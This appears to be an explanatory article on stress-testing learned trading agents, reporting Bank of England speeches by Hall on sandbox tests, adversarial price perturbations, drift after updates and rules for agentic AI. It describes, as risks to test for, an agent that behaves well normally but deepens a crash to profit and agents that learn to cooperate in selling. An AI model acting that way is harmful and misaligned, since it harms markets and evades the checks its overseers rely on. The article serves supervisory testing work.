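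One proposal was to test such agents in a sandbox with other agents to see whether they sell at the same time or learn to cooperate. Hall also wanted testers to use adversarial methods to create stress scenarios, because neural networks don't always respond smoothly. In a well-known example, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and an image classifier then confidently labelled it a gibbon. A tiny change in prices might similarly flip an agent from buying to selling. To check the example market maker for this, a tester could shift one quote in the order book by the smallest possible amount and see whether its orders changed sharply.

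Hall also worried that an agent might learn to profit from instability. Such an agent might behave well on every normal day but deepen a fall in prices during a shock, because that is when it earns most. Stress tests should therefore measure how an agent responds as well as how much it loses. A test based only on losses would favour the version that sold everything in the large-seller scenario.

An agent can also change after it has passed its tests. Hall warned that a network may forget what it learned earlier as it learns new things, and that other agents may influence what it learns. The annual review in the EU regulation could come far too late for an agent that learns every night. The firm could freeze the agent between tests or rerun a fixed set of scenarios after each update, though freezing gives other traders time to study it.

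Hall said managers are responsible for the whole model, including any behaviour that a simplified explanation leaves out. A manager who finds that too risky could use neural networks to discover trading signals and a simpler algorithm to act on them. Hall understood this to be current practice in 2024. The simpler algorithm would be much easier to test, but the firm would lose some of the flexibility that makes a learned agent attractive.

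Hall spoke again in November 2026, at a workshop on quantitative finance, in a talk published in the Bank of England's *Speeches* as *Principals and Agents*. The warnings Jakubowski reported the next day closely match those of 2024, but by then the Bank was also considering new rules. In June, Breeden had said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Seers in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

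If new rules require sandbox tests, regulators will have to decide how realistic the other agents in the sandbox must be. Hall's 2024 speech did not set a standard for this. The credibility assessment for driving simulators is a starting point, but a firm would still need records of real orders to show that its simulated traders react as real ones do.
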